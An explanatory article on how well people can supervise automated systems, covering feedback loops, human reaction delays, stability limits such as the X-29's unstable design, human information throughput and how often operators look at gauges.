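# How well people can supervise autonomous systems: response times, limited attention, and which decisions to leave to the system

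## What does it mean for a person to supervise an autonomous system?

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for a machine, watches it and sometimes intervenes, while a computer controls it from moment to moment. Airline pilots do this when the autopilot is on, and staff at power stations and chemical plants do it for much of a shift. The operator is the person who controls or supervises a machine or process. The controlled system, which engineers also call the plant, is the machine or process whose behaviour the operator wants to keep within bounds. Much of the vocabulary comes from Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who was writing on the subject by the 1960s.

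Designers usually keep the operator in charge by displaying the machine's sensor readings. The computer gets the same readings sooner and can act on them faster, but designers who automate the routine work tend to leave a person responsible for whatever falls outside it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argues that automation may enlarge the problems with the human operator instead of removing them.

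### The feedback loop

Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, a chapter from an engineering textbook, opens with the example of a household furnace, which has all the main parts of a feedback control system. The thermometer inside the thermostat is the sensor. The controller is the thermostat's logic, which compares the reading with the temperature someone has chosen. The gas valve and furnace are the actuator, the part that can change the temperature. The house is the controlled system. Suppose it is 50°F outside and the thermostat setting changes from 55°F to 65°F at six in the morning. The furnace runs until the room is slightly above 65°F, then shuts off. When the room cools to slightly below 65°F, the furnace lights again.

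The loop here is a physical path. Heat warms the air, the air warms the sensor, the sensor signals the controller, and the controller opens or shuts the valve that controls the heat. If any link breaks, the loop is open. A furnace on a timer is an open-loop system because it runs for the same hours regardless of room temperature.

A car's cruise control shows how much feedback can reduce error. With the throttle fixed at the position that gives 65 miles per hour on a flat road, a 1% hill slows the car to 60. A controller can instead read the speedometer and open the throttle in proportion to the error, with 100 miles per hour of correction for each mile per hour of error. By the textbook's arithmetic, the same hill then slows the car by 5/101 of a mile per hour, or about 0.05.

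A controller acts on the reading, though, and the reading can differ from what people care about. One of the textbook's authors had new ovens installed against a wall with the thermostat on the other side. When dinner is baking on a cold day, the heat from the oven warms the thermostat, so the furnace stays off and his study gets cold. He knows the study is cold but the controller can't detect it, which is one reason to keep a person involved. A person who has only the reading to go on can make the same mistake as the thermostat. The same chapter repeats a story about a new worker at a nitroglycerin factory who was told to keep "that reading" below 300 degrees. His supervisor found him holding the thermometer under the cold tap.

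### Delay, bandwidth and stability

Delay is the time between a change in the controlled system and the correction made in response. If a thermostat's reading lags by five minutes while the furnace warms the room by a fifth of a degree a minute, the room overshoots its target by one degree. When a person controls a system continuously, engineers use the term "effective delay" for the time between a change on the display and the operator's matching response. This delay is a fraction of a second at best.

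Bandwidth is the highest frequency at which a signal varies appreciably, or the highest frequency a controller can follow. Outdoor temperature rises and falls about once a day, which is slow enough for a furnace to keep up easily. A controller with a bandwidth of one cycle per second can follow a signal that repeats every second but will miss most of one that repeats ten times a second.

The *Introduction* on FBSwiki, the online companion to a control textbook, defines a loop as stable if bounded disturbances give bounded errors. Suppose a controller checks a room's temperature once an hour and applies a correction one and a half times the size of the error. A room 1 degree too cold becomes half a degree too warm, then a quarter of a degree too cold, and the error dies away. If the correction is three times the error, the room goes from 1 degree too cold to 2 too warm, then 4 too cold, then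 8 too warm. The sensor and the furnace both work, but the feedback makes the loop unstable, as it does when someone turns up a public-address system until it squeals. A long delay can also make the loop unstable, because the controller keeps correcting an error that has already gone.

Other controlled systems are unstable without a controller. A Segway, the two-wheeled upright scooter, falls over when its control is off. In such a system, an uncorrected error grows in proportion to e^(λt), where t is time and λ is the divergence rate. The doubling time T satisfies e^(λT) = 2, so T ≈ 0.69/λ. If the divergence rate is 0.35 per second, the doubling time is about 2 seconds, and a lean of 1 degree grows to about 8 degrees in 6 seconds.

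Before a correction takes effect, the error multiplies by 2 raised to the power (delay ÷ doubling time). With a delay of one second, an error that doubles every two seconds grows by a factor of 1.4, which a controller can usually handle, but one that doubles every quarter of a second grows by a factor of 16. Stein (2003) observed that most of the dangerous jobs that engineers give to automatic control involve "divergence rates violent enough to elude manual control". In those cases, even the best display would not make it possible for a person to be the controller.

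### Controlling, approving, watching

People can help control a machine in three broad ways. In direct control, which textbooks call manual control, the operator reads the display and moves the controls. In the approval arrangement, the machine decides what to do but waits for a person to approve each action. In the third arrangement, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and may intervene.

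Patriot, the American air-defence missile system, can run in either of the last two ways. According to *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, by Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, an operator must approve each launch in the semi-automatic mode. In the automatic mode, the computer launches the missile unless the operator vetoes it within about 15 seconds. The equipment and the screen are the same in both modes, but if the operator does nothing, a missile launches only in the automatic mode.

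That test works generally. An operator in direct control who does nothing leaves the controlled system without corrections. One who withholds approval stops the machine, which is harmless if stopping is safe and dangerous if it isn't. One who is only watching and does nothing has, in effect, agreed. The operator's delay also falls in a different place each time. Under direct control it slows every correction, and under approval it slows every action. For an operator who watches, it costs nothing until something goes wrong, and then it includes the time needed to notice. (Engineers have cut the range more finely, into scales with as many as ten levels of automation.)

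### "In the loop" and "on the loop"

Most public discussion of these arrangements uses different terms, often loosely, such as "in the loop," "on the loop" and "out of the loop." Barshi (2024), a NASA researcher who studies pilots and air traffic controllers, gives their current meanings in aviation in *In, On, and Out of the Loop*. He uses them to describe how much control a person has. In the debate over autonomous weapons, the definitions in Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) are based on who may release force.

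| Phrase | Aviation (Barshi) | Weapons (Human Rights Watch) |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | The person has direct control of the machine | The machine selects targets and delivers force only on a human command |
| On the loop | The person supervises and must be ready to step in | The machine acts under the oversight of a person who can override it |
| Out of the loop | The person has no control, or no feedback on what the automation is doing | The machine selects targets and delivers force without human input |

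An operator who presses a button to approve a launch but steers nothing is in the loop under the weapons definition, but may not be under the aviation definition. Psychologists also use "out of the loop" to describe an operator who has lost track of the situation after watching instead of controlling. This can happen even to someone with full authority and a complete set of displays.

DiNapoli (2026), an Army lawyer, argues in *The End of the Loop* that the American military should stop using phrases such as "in the loop" and "on the loop". He traces the usage to a 1965 review for NASA, which sorted control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. His main complaint is that whether a person is in the loop or on it depends on where one draws the loop. Adaptive cruise control, for example, adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. If the process is driving the car, the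 driver who steers and switches the cruise control on and off is in the loop. If the process is keeping speed and distance, the same driver is on the loop. DiNapoli also cites disagreement over whether a person can be out of the loop at all. A former NATO secretary general counts a person who gives only the initial order as out of the loop, while the American judge James Baker holds that a human is always in it, since a human wrote the code and chose to deploy the machine.

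DiNapoli's other complaint is more serious, I think it fair to say, for anyone who writes rules.

The phrases don't specify how closely a person must be involved, so they apply equally to someone who isn't paying attention and someone who understands the situation. His example is an Army gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, where the operator has so little time that pressing the button is close to a formality. Human Rights Watch allowed for this in its own scheme by classing on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous where the supervision is very limited.

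Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that part of the confusion comes from ordinary speech. A person kept "in the loop" at work receives information but usually isn't expected to act on it. In a control loop, information comes in from sensors and instructions go back out to actuators. They argue that the AI decision systems now in use have no such return path, so the phrase "human in the loop" gives unjustified reassurance. That seems right for a program that scores loan applications and never receives data on who repaid. The argument doesn't apply to an autopilot or a power station, where the hardware includes a control loop and one can ask which signals reach the operator, which actuators the operator can move, and how long the round trip takes.

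### Sheridan's supervisor

The name "supervisory control" is based on an analogy with an office. A supervisor gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. The more capable the staff, the less the supervisor deals with the details. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) replace the staff with a computer. In their strict definition, one or more operators set the initial conditions for a computer, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer closes a control loop through sensors, actuators and the outside world. A broader definition also includes computers that only process data for a display, or expand a command into detailed steps, without responding to new readings on their own.

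Under the strict definition, the computer acts on new information with no more than a blanket authorisation. The operator may be unable to tell whether the computer is working this way, because everything the operator sees and does passes through it.

Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, draws the arrangement as one loop inside another. The inner loop runs between the computer and the controlled system, and the outer loop runs through the person and the computer. The arrangement saves time because only the inner loop has to keep ahead of the doubling time, while the outer loop just has to keep up with changes in goals and conditions. But if the inner loop fails, the person may have to do its work at the same speed.

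Sheridan gives the supervisor five tasks. The supervisor plans what the computer should do and when to shut it down, then teaches it the plan through commands or a program. While the system runs, the supervisor monitors it, making small adjustments to its settings, and intervenes in the automatic control to stop a task, deal with an emergency or carry out repairs. The fifth task is to learn from the experience in order to plan better next time. Monitoring and adjustment repeat quickly, while learning feeds back into planning slowly. In Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest case, the "computer" is a few relays in a lift. The attendant monitors by watching for passengers, and intervenes by pressing "door open" when one approaches as the doors begin to close.

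Sheridan's short essay *Automation* lists diagnosis as a separate task between monitoring and intervening. Diagnosis takes little time for a lift attendant, who can see at a glance what is wrong, but a control room operator who notices an alarm may still have to work out its cause before knowing what to do.

People and computers divide these tasks differently from one industry to the next. In the nuclear plants Sheridan and Hennessy describe, automatic safeguards respond to extreme abnormalities, for instance by injecting coolant at high pressure, while the operators take the follow-up actions and manage milder failures themselves. They reported a general belief that people were far better than computers at handling non-routine circumstances. That belief was about the computers of 1984, but part of the reason they gave doesn't depend on the date. Engineers often can't write down what good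 control would be in a non-routine situation, or which equations the system obeys.

In the same report, Sheridan and Hennessy acknowledge that a person supervising a complex system that acts partly on its own can't be aware of every event in it, and may be unable to weigh all the relevant factors even with every reading available. They therefore wanted displays that give the operator only what a particular decision requires, in the most understandable form, with alerts and the likely results of each option. Designers can build such displays for the decisions they foresee, but an operator facing an unforeseen fault may need readings that the display omits.

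## How fast can a person close a control loop?

An operator with the right reading on the display still needs time to turn it into a correction. Engineers began to measure that time seriously during the Second World War, when gunners had to keep power-driven guns on moving targets. Before the war, two British researchers, Crowley and Skan, had written that a mathematical study of piloted flight was almost impossible, because a pilot who changed aircraft would also change his methods, perhaps without knowing it.

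Arnold Tustin, an electrical engineer in wartime England, tested gunners. According to McRuer and Krendel's *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior* (1974), he hoped to find a roughly linear relation between the error the gunner saw and the movement of his hand. The existing theory of servomechanisms (machines that drive an error towards zero) would then cover the gunner too. Tustin split the response into a part that follows the error by a fixed rule and a remainder, the "remnant", which looks like random noise. The Cambridge psychologist Kenneth Craik, who also treated the operator as part of a control system, thought the most marked feature of the brain's contribution was its time lag.

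### What the operator adds to the loop

In the standard experiment, a person uses a small stick to try to keep a line on a fixed mark on a screen. The distance between the line and the mark is the error, which is the difference between an unpredictably moving target and the output of a simulated machine. The person sees only the error, not the target or the output separately.

McRuer and Krendel show recordings of a professional instructor pilot controlling several simulated machines. In one, the stick set how fast the output moved, much as a steering wheel sets how fast a car's heading changes. The pilot's stick movements were almost a rescaled copy of the error, delayed by 0.14 seconds. In another, the stick set the output's acceleration, as it does for the attitude of a spacecraft with no damping. The pilot's stick movements then followed the error's rate of change, with a delay of 0.43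 seconds.

The same pilot was a different kind of controller for each machine, and the reason is simple bookkeeping. A machine whose stick sets a rate adds up the stick movements over time to produce its output. One whose stick sets an acceleration adds them up twice, and the pilot undoes one of those steps by responding to the error's rate of change. If the stick sets a position, the machine adds up nothing, so the operator does it, moving the stick in proportion to the running total of the error. Either way, operator and machine together add up once, after a delay. The American control engineer Duane McRuer and his colleagues turned this regularity into the crossover model:

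Yp · Yc ≈ ωc · e^(−τs) / s

Yp describes the operator as the ratio of stick movement to error, and Yc describes the controlled system as the ratio of output to stick movement. Their product describes the whole path from error to output. Multiplying by s means taking the rate of change, and dividing by s means adding up over time. The factor e^(−τs) represents the effective delay of τ seconds. The crossover frequency ωc sets how strongly the operator and system together correct an error. It is measured in radians per second, and 6.28 radians per second is one cycle per second, or 1 Hz.

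The output moves towards the target at a speed equal to ωc times the error τ seconds earlier. If ωc is 5 per second and the error is 1 centimetre, the output starts to close the gap at 5 centimetres per second once the delay has passed.

The path from error to output amplifies errors that vary more slowly than the crossover frequency, ωc, and the feedback then cancels most of them. It reduces faster errors, and the feedback has little effect on those. The model is accurate only near ωc, but the loop's stability depends mainly on its behaviour there. Operators also compensate for the sensitivity of the control. If an engineer doubles the output per unit of stick movement, a practised operator halves the stick movement, and ωc stays about the same.

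| Simulated machine | What the stick movement follows | Effective delay, example pilot | Effective delay, averaged experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stick sets a rate | The error | 0.14 s | 0.18 s |
| Stick sets an acceleration | The error's rate of change | 0.43 s | 0.33 s |
| Mildly unstable, error doubles in 0.35 s | The error | 0.07 s | 0.13 s |
| Unstable with an added lag, error doubles in 0.46 s | The error plus its rate of change | 0.20 s | – |

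The example pilot's figures are rough because McRuer and Krendel estimated them by eye, sliding one time trace from a single highly trained person along another until the two matched. The averages in the last column come from a more formal frequency analysis. The systems rank in the same order in both columns, but in the averages the extra delay for acceleration control falls from 0.29 to 0.15 seconds and the delay for the unstable system nearly doubles.

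An effective delay of 0.13 seconds is more plausible than one of 0.07 seconds. The retina takes 50 to 70 milliseconds to respond, and the nerves and muscles of the arm need about 70 more. The effective delay could be shorter than that sum because it is a net figure, reduced by any short-range anticipation by the operator, but 0.07 seconds would still be a poor basis for a design.

The lecture slides in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Manual Control II* report that responding to a signal's rate of change typically adds 0.1 to 0.25 seconds of processing, and that pilots give poor ratings to machines that require it. A quickened display, which adds the rate of change to the signal, can do this work for them. A free-moving stick with no spring to push against adds about 0.1 seconds because the operator has to keep track of where the hand is. A faster-moving target shortens the delay somewhat, mostly because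 the operator tenses the arm.

All these figures describe operators near their best. The subjects in the averaged experiments were motivated, well trained and fully attentive, and the experimenters kept out heat, noise and vibration. An operator who has been passively watching a machine and must suddenly take over will need much longer.

### How much correction a delay allows

A delay limits how strongly the operator can correct. Suppose the error swings back and forth in a regular wave. A correction that arrives half a cycle late pushes in the same direction as the error and makes it larger. Adding up over time makes any wave a quarter of a cycle late, which is π/2 radians. The delay contributes a further ωτ radians at frequency ω, so it hurts fast waves more than slow ones. At the crossover frequency, where a wave returns at its original size, the total has to stay below half a cycle, or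 π radians:

π/2 + ωc·τ < π, and therefore ωc·τ < π/2

When the crossover frequency ωc multiplied by the delay equals π/2, the loop oscillates indefinitely with a period of four delays. For a delay of 0.14 seconds, that is one cycle every 0.56 seconds. Above π/2 the oscillations grow, and an operator who tries to stop them by correcting harder raises ωc and makes them worse.

A loop at this limit would be useless in practice, so engineers keep an angle in reserve, called the phase margin, equal to π/2 − ωc·τ. *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral* (Grauer, 2025) gives 45 degrees, or π/4 radians, as a typical requirement in flight control. With that margin, the highest crossover frequency is ωc = π/(4τ), or 0.785 divided by the delay. This is about 5.6 radians per second (0.9 Hz) for the example pilot's delay of 0.14 seconds, but only 1.8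 radians per second (0.3 Hz) for a delay of 0.43 seconds.

Left to themselves, operators choose something close to this for rate control. In the averaged experiments, their crossover was 4.75 radians per second, which leaves a phase margin of about 41 degrees. With acceleration control, the crossover was 3.25 radians per second and the margin fell to about 29 degrees, evidently because the operators preferred a less stable loop to a very slow one.

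The effect on accuracy follows from what McRuer and Krendel call the one-third law. The mean squared error, as a fraction of the target's mean squared movement, is about one third of (ωi/ωc)², where ωi is the target's bandwidth and ωc is the crossover frequency. For a target with a bandwidth of 1 radian per second, whose fastest components repeat about every six seconds, the typical error is about 10% of the target's movement when the crossover frequency is 5.6 radians per second, and about a third when it is 1.8. As the target's bandwidth approaches the crossover frequency, late corrections begin to add more error than they remove. Trained operators respond by correcting less, and their crossover frequency drops well below its usual value.

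### Systems that run away

There is a separate limit on how quickly an unstable machine can diverge before a person loses control of it. Henry Jex, J. D. McDonnell and A. V. Phatak devised the critical tracking task in the 1960s to measure it. In a trial, which takes about a minute, the operator tries to keep a line at the centre of a screen while a computer steadily raises the divergence rate λ, until the line runs off the edge. The value of λ at that moment is the operator's score. The tremor of the operator's hand is enough to start the line moving, so the task needs no added disturbance.

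In the simplest version, the operator pushes back in proportion to the error, after the usual delay:

rate of change of error = λ · (error now) − K · (error τ seconds ago)

K, the strength of the correction, has to be larger than λ, or the correction won't outweigh the error's tendency to grow, even when the error is holding steady. It can't be much larger, though, because strong delayed corrections cause oscillation. As λ rises, the range of workable values for K shrinks to nothing.

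The same accounting of lateness shows where that happens. An unstable machine of this kind makes a slow wave almost half a cycle late by itself. At frequency ω the angle it leaves to spare is arctan(ω/λ), and the operator's delay uses up ωτ of it. Control therefore requires ωτ < arctan(ω/λ). The arctangent of a positive number is always smaller than the number, so ωτ must also be less than ω/λ. Cancelling ω gives

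λτ < 1

An uncorrected error grows as e^(λt), so it must grow by no more than a factor of e (about 2.7) during the delay τ before a correction takes effect. This means its doubling time must be longer than 0.69τ.

The scores agree fairly well with this. Allen and Jex, in *Visual-Motor Response of Crewmen During a Simulated 90-Day Space Mission*, describe the score as roughly the inverse of the operator's delay, and in their data the correlation between the two was 0.86. A delay of 0.13 seconds implies a score near 7.7 per second, or a doubling time of 0.09 seconds. With a machine that had an added lag, the example pilot needed 0.20 seconds, which implies a score of 5 per second and a doubling time of 0.14 seconds.

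A fully concentrated person loses control at those doubling times, and comfortable control requires a system that diverges much more slowly. If λτ is 0.5, no choice of K can provide a phase margin above about 16 degrees. A margin of 45 degrees requires λτ to be no more than about 0.16. With a delay of 0.13 seconds, that means a doubling time of nearly 0.6 seconds, six times as long as the one at which control is lost. When Allen and Jex wanted their subjects to track steadily for two minutes, they set the divergence rate at 2 per second, a doubling time of 0.35 seconds. They used 1.25 per second, or 0.55 seconds, for a harder version in which the operator also had to respond to the rate of change.

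### Practice and preview

Skilled people, however, don't wait for errors. A racing driver starts to turn before the car has left the line, and a pianist couldn't play well if every note had to wait for the sound of the last one. An experiment in which the target moves at random and the subject sees only the error leaves little room for this anticipation, which is most of what skill is for.

Practice helps at first. Allen and Jex trained four men who were about to spend 90 days sealed in a space station simulator. All four reached stable scores on the critical task within about 100 trials. During the confinement they did several trials three times a week, and with one exception their scores kept rising slightly. Allen and Jex attribute these gains to continued conditioning of nerves and muscles, as in a sport that needs strength. All four men's scores dipped in the ninth week, when other researchers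 recorded low spirits, more hostility and less sleep. The men's scores covered the same range as those of professional pilots and astronaut candidates tested earlier.

On the steady tracking tasks, training raised the men's crossover frequency while their phase margin shrank, so they had learned, in part, to work closer to instability.

Preview makes a bigger difference, but to how closely the operator can follow a target. McRuer and Krendel describe a progression in which operators first respond to the error alone, then also to the target itself when they can see it, and finally, when the pattern is familiar, make a practised movement that needs little feedback. On a predictable course this can cancel most of the delay in following, and the one-third law no longer applies. Preview does not change the stability limits, because they concern what happens to an error once it exists, and starting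 a movement early changes neither λ nor τ. In an unstable machine the errors come largely from gusts and the operator's own unsteadiness, which nobody can preview.

The condition λτ < 1 applies to a controller that responds in proportion to a delayed error. A controller with an exact model of the machine could use its own recent commands to predict the machine's current state, and in theory it could stabilize a system beyond that limit. But any error in the delayed reading grows by a factor of e^(λτ) in the prediction, so the method is most fragile when λτ is large, which is also when it is most needed. People probably do some of this prediction, but the close match between critical scores and inverse delays suggests that it helps them only a little.

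### An aircraft that no pilot could stabilise unaided

Balancing a stick on the hand illustrates this limit. In Stein's simplified equations, with all the mass at the top, a stick of length L has a divergence rate of √(g/L), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A one-metre stick diverges at 3.1 per second, so its lean doubles in 0.22 seconds, and shorter sticks fall faster. Stein assumed that people are good controllers up to about 2 Hz and calculated that balancing gets dramatically harder below about a foot and a half. Calculating from the operator's delay gives nearly the same length. The operator has to respond to the stick's rate of fall as well as its angle, so the relevant delay is about 0.20 seconds. This puts the limit on the divergence rate at about 5 per second, which corresponds to a stick of 39 centimetres, or 15 inches.

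The X-29, an experimental American jet with forward-swept wings, first flew in 1984. Most aircraft get their stability from a tail that pushes down while the wing lifts, which adds drag. The X-29's designers avoided that drag by accepting an unstable aircraft, whose nose would swing away from its course if nothing corrected it. At the design point, the divergence rate was 6 per second, so an uncorrected error would double in 0.12 seconds. If the growth continued at that rate, a pitch error of a tenth of a degree would reach 40 degrees in one second.

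With a delay of 0.20 seconds, λτ is 1.2, which is past the limit. The control surfaces also take time to move. In the actuator model that Grauer reproduces, this adds the equivalent of about 0.08 seconds and brings λτ to 1.7. The divergence rate varied with flight conditions, and detailed models of the aircraft put it at 1.5 per second at approach speed and 5.2 at nine-tenths of the speed of sound. With both delays included, λτ ranges from about 0.4 to 1.4. A very good pilot might have held the aircraft for a while at the lowest rate, but not at the highest.

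Computers stabilised the X-29 instead, sending up to 40 commands to the control surfaces each second (NASA, 2021). The aircraft had three digital computers, each with an analogue backup. Christian Gelzer, a NASA historian, told CNN that if all three failed together, the engineers expected the aircraft to break up before the pilot could eject. The pilot still chose where the aircraft went, and the computers turned the pilot's commands into movements of the control surfaces.

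Even the computers had little to spare. Stein's analysis rests on a theorem by the engineer Hendrik Bode, under which feedback that suppresses disturbances at some frequencies must amplify them at others, and must do so more if the machine is unstable. For an idealised controller, the amplification at the worst frequencies is

Ms = e^((πλ + Ω1)/Ωa)

Ω1 is roughly the highest frequency at which the controller performs well, and Ωa is the highest at which the hardware still behaves predictably. Stein's values for the X-29 were 3 and 40 radians per second, which give an Ms of about 1.7, within the usually recommended range of 1.3 to 2. If a person with a bandwidth of 2 Hz replaces the computer, Ωa falls to 12.6 radians per second and Ms rises to 5.7, so almost any small error by the operator would be enough to lose the aircraft.

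Grauer, a NASA engineer who rechecked this analysis for a newer unstable aircraft, disputes where the figure of 40 came from. Stein put the first structural vibrations of such an aircraft at about that frequency, but they are nearer 70 in the X-29's documents. Grauer still confirms the general conclusion. In the detailed models, the phase margin under computer control falls from 49 degrees at approach speed to 35 degrees at the fastest condition. The design teams had argued for years over which of them was failing to meet the 45-degree requirement, and the programme eventually had to relax it.

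## How must information match the dynamics of the system it describes?

The delays in the previous section were measured in people watching a single moving line. A supervisor in a control room has hundreds of readings, can look at only a few at a time, and acts on values that are already seconds old. For the readings to help, the supervisor has to take in information as fast as uncertainty about the machine grows, look at each reading often enough to catch its changes, and act before the reading goes out of date.

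### How much information a person can use

One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely answers. Choosing one of eight equally likely actions takes 3 bits, and choosing one of about a thousand takes 10. Throughput is the rate, in bits per second, at which a person can turn information into chosen actions. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates it at about 10 bits per second. Meister described throughput to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, as the number of binary decisions a person can make in a second.

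Their simplest example is a typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, compared with the 5 or 6 bits needed to pick one key out of several dozen if all were equally likely. The typist therefore handles about 10 bits a second. Typists depend on this predictability, and their speed drops sharply when they copy random characters.

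Slow fingers don't seem to explain the figure. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and then solves it, so the looking and the moving happen separately. The cube has about 2^65 arrangements, and one champion took in which of them he had in about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. Zheng and Meister collected estimates for a dozen activities, including these:

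| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 |
| Choosing a response to a signal | about 5 |
| Playing Tetris | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Laboratory movement tasks | 10–12 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

The highest estimates of human throughput are ten times the lowest. That range hardly affects the gap Zheng and Meister want to explain: the colour-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, and a typist uses roughly one bit in a hundred million. It matters to an engineer, though, because a tenfold range in throughput means a tenfold range in how unstable a machine a person might handle.

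Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. He said including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate", though he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks. His objection matters here because balancing is a control task. A practised pilot holding an aircraft steady may be using some of that unconscious capacity, but an operator who reads a pressure off a screen and decides which valve to close probably isn't.

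Throughput also varies with what the task requires. In *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, Lam and Zénon (2021) asked 11 people to follow a moving target with a joystick. They reasoned that a predictable movement takes almost no effort to follow, so they separated the part of each person's movement that came from prediction from the part that came from corrections. The corrections carried between 1 and 12 bits per second, and the rate rose as the target became less predictable. Lam and Zénon suggest that people put in effort where it improves the result. If so, a low measured rate may mean only that the task was easy.

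Other measurements are lower than 10 bits per second. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports about 5 to 6 bits per second for people pointing at targets with a mouse, and the rate varied little with the difficulty of the target. Many operators now enter their commands this way. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* gives 3 to 4 bits per second for cognitive control, a high-level process that works on what the senses have already encoded. The rate for diagnosing an unfamiliar fault is probably closer to that than to the rate for typing.

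Choosing between responses also adds to the delay. In the 1880s the German psychologist Julius Merkel measured how quickly people reacted when each possible signal had its own response. Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966), in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, cite his results of 187 milliseconds with one possible signal and 622 with ten. Choosing among ten equally likely signals takes 3.3 bits, so the extra 435 milliseconds is about 0.13 seconds per bit. In the tracking experiments, by contrast, the operator always knew which control to move. An operator facing ten possible faults will rarely have responses as simple as those of Merkel's subjects.

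### How much information an unstable system requires

Suppose a controller knows that a stick's lean is within a range one degree wide. If the difference between any two possible leans doubles every two seconds, the range will be two degrees wide after two seconds. One bit ("left half" or "right half") narrows it to one degree again. The controller therefore needs at least one bit per doubling time. With less, the range keeps widening, and no single correction can suit every lean within it.

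This is the data-rate theorem. In terms of the divergence rate λ, one bit per doubling time is λ/ln 2 bits per second, or about 1.44λ. When a system can diverge in several independent ways, the requirements add up:

R > (λ₁ + λ₂ + …) / ln 2

R is the information reaching the controller, in bits per second, and the sum includes only the motions that grow. Motions that die out by themselves need no information for stability, but an operator who wants to hold them accurately still needs readings. Khojasteh, Tallapragada and colleagues (2016) explain in *The value of timing information in event-triggered control* that the requirement is the same whatever the delays and whether readings arrive regularly or irregularly. They also show that shrinking the error at a rate σ, rather than just containing it, requires (λ + σ)/ln 2 bits per second. Halving the error every second therefore takes one more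 bit per second than containing it.

The formula is exact for linear systems, in which doubling a disturbance doubles its effect. For nonlinear systems, holding the system at one point, keeping it within a region and recovering it from anywhere are fundamentally different problems, according to *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019). The formula is therefore safest to use for small departures from a steady state.

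*Theory and implementation of event-triggered stabilization over digital channels* (Khojasteh, Hedayatpour and Franceschetti, 2019) tested this on a real machine, an 18-centimetre plywood pendulum kept upright by two small propellers. The pendulum's divergence rate was 7.32 per second, so stabilizing it required 10.56 bits per second, slightly more than the typist's whole output. The sensor sent a message only when the controller's estimate had drifted by a set amount, so the timing of each message carried information as well as its contents. When messages took at most 6 milliseconds to arrive, they needed only one bit each, and the sensor sent 8.66 bits per second because the timing supplied the rest. When messages could take up to 15 milliseconds, the controller was less sure when each had been sent, so each message needed 7 bits.

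An alarm also conveys information through its timing. An operator who knows the alarm's limit and trusts the alarm can tell from its silence that the monitored value is still within that limit. In the 2016 analysis, which leaves out disturbances, timing gives no advantage once the longest possible delay reaches one doubling time.

Putting the human figure of 10 bits per second into the theorem gives an arithmetic comparison, not a test. That rate would be enough for a divergence rate of 10 × ln 2, or about 6.9 per second, which is a doubling time of a tenth of a second. People lose control at close to these rates in the critical tracking task, but the operator's delay explains those scores without reference to throughput. The 10 bits per second also come from activities such as typing and memorising cards, which don't involve stabilising anything, and the full range of 5 to 50 bits would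 put the limit anywhere between 3.5 and 35 per second. The theorem also gives a minimum for an ideal controller that uses every bit on the diverging motion, and people are unlikely to be that efficient.

Under the theorem, a slow process whose error doubles every minute requires one bit a minute, which any operator can manage. Watching many such processes at once is difficult because, as Meister told Scientific American, the brain can do only one thing at a time.

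### How often an operator has to look

A signal of bandwidth W can be reconstructed from 2W evenly spaced readings per second, according to the sampling theorem, which Claude Shannon brought into information theory. Someone who takes fewer readings will miss fast changes. For example, a gauge that swings up and down once a minute will seem motionless to someone who checks it exactly once a minute.

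The psychologist John Senders proposed in the 1950s that people who watch several dials look at each one at about this rate. In the 1966 experiments for NASA, he and his colleagues seated final-year high school students in front of six dials whose needles moved at random, each with a different bandwidth. The students had to press a switch whenever any needle went beyond 40 on a scale from −50 to 50. After they had practised for ten hours, a camera filmed their eyes at 12 frames per second.

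Each look took about 0.4 seconds on average, including the eye movement, so a person could make 2.5 looks per second, which should be enough for signals whose bandwidths add up to 1.25 Hz. The six dials' bandwidths added up to 1.20 Hz, intended as almost a full load. The averages come from three people because one student's recording had a dial that wasn't working and the camera ran at the wrong speed for another.

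| Bandwidth of dial | Predicted looks per second | Looks on film | Looks after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 Hz | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| 0.32 Hz | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| 0.20 Hz | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| 0.12 Hz | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| 0.05 Hz | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 0.03 Hz | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

The correction accounts for looks that the film couldn't show, because two looks in a row at the same dial appear as one long look. Senders and colleagues estimated how often this happened by assuming that the students chose dials at random, in proportion to bandwidth, so the corrected figures include part of the theory. The correction adds two thirds to the figure for the fastest dial and almost nothing to the figure for the slowest.

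The students looked more often at faster dials, but the differences were smaller than the theory predicts. Each extra hertz of bandwidth brought 1.34 more looks per second rather than the predicted 2. They looked at the slowest dial nearly four times as often as they needed to, and at the fastest somewhat less often than they needed to. Senders and colleagues thought the students looked at the slow dials so often because they forgot the readings. The theory allows ten seconds or more between looks at these dials, and by then the observer is unsure what the last reading was. They suggested that the students looked less often at the fast dials because a brief look also reveals the needle's speed, which in theory halves the number of looks required.

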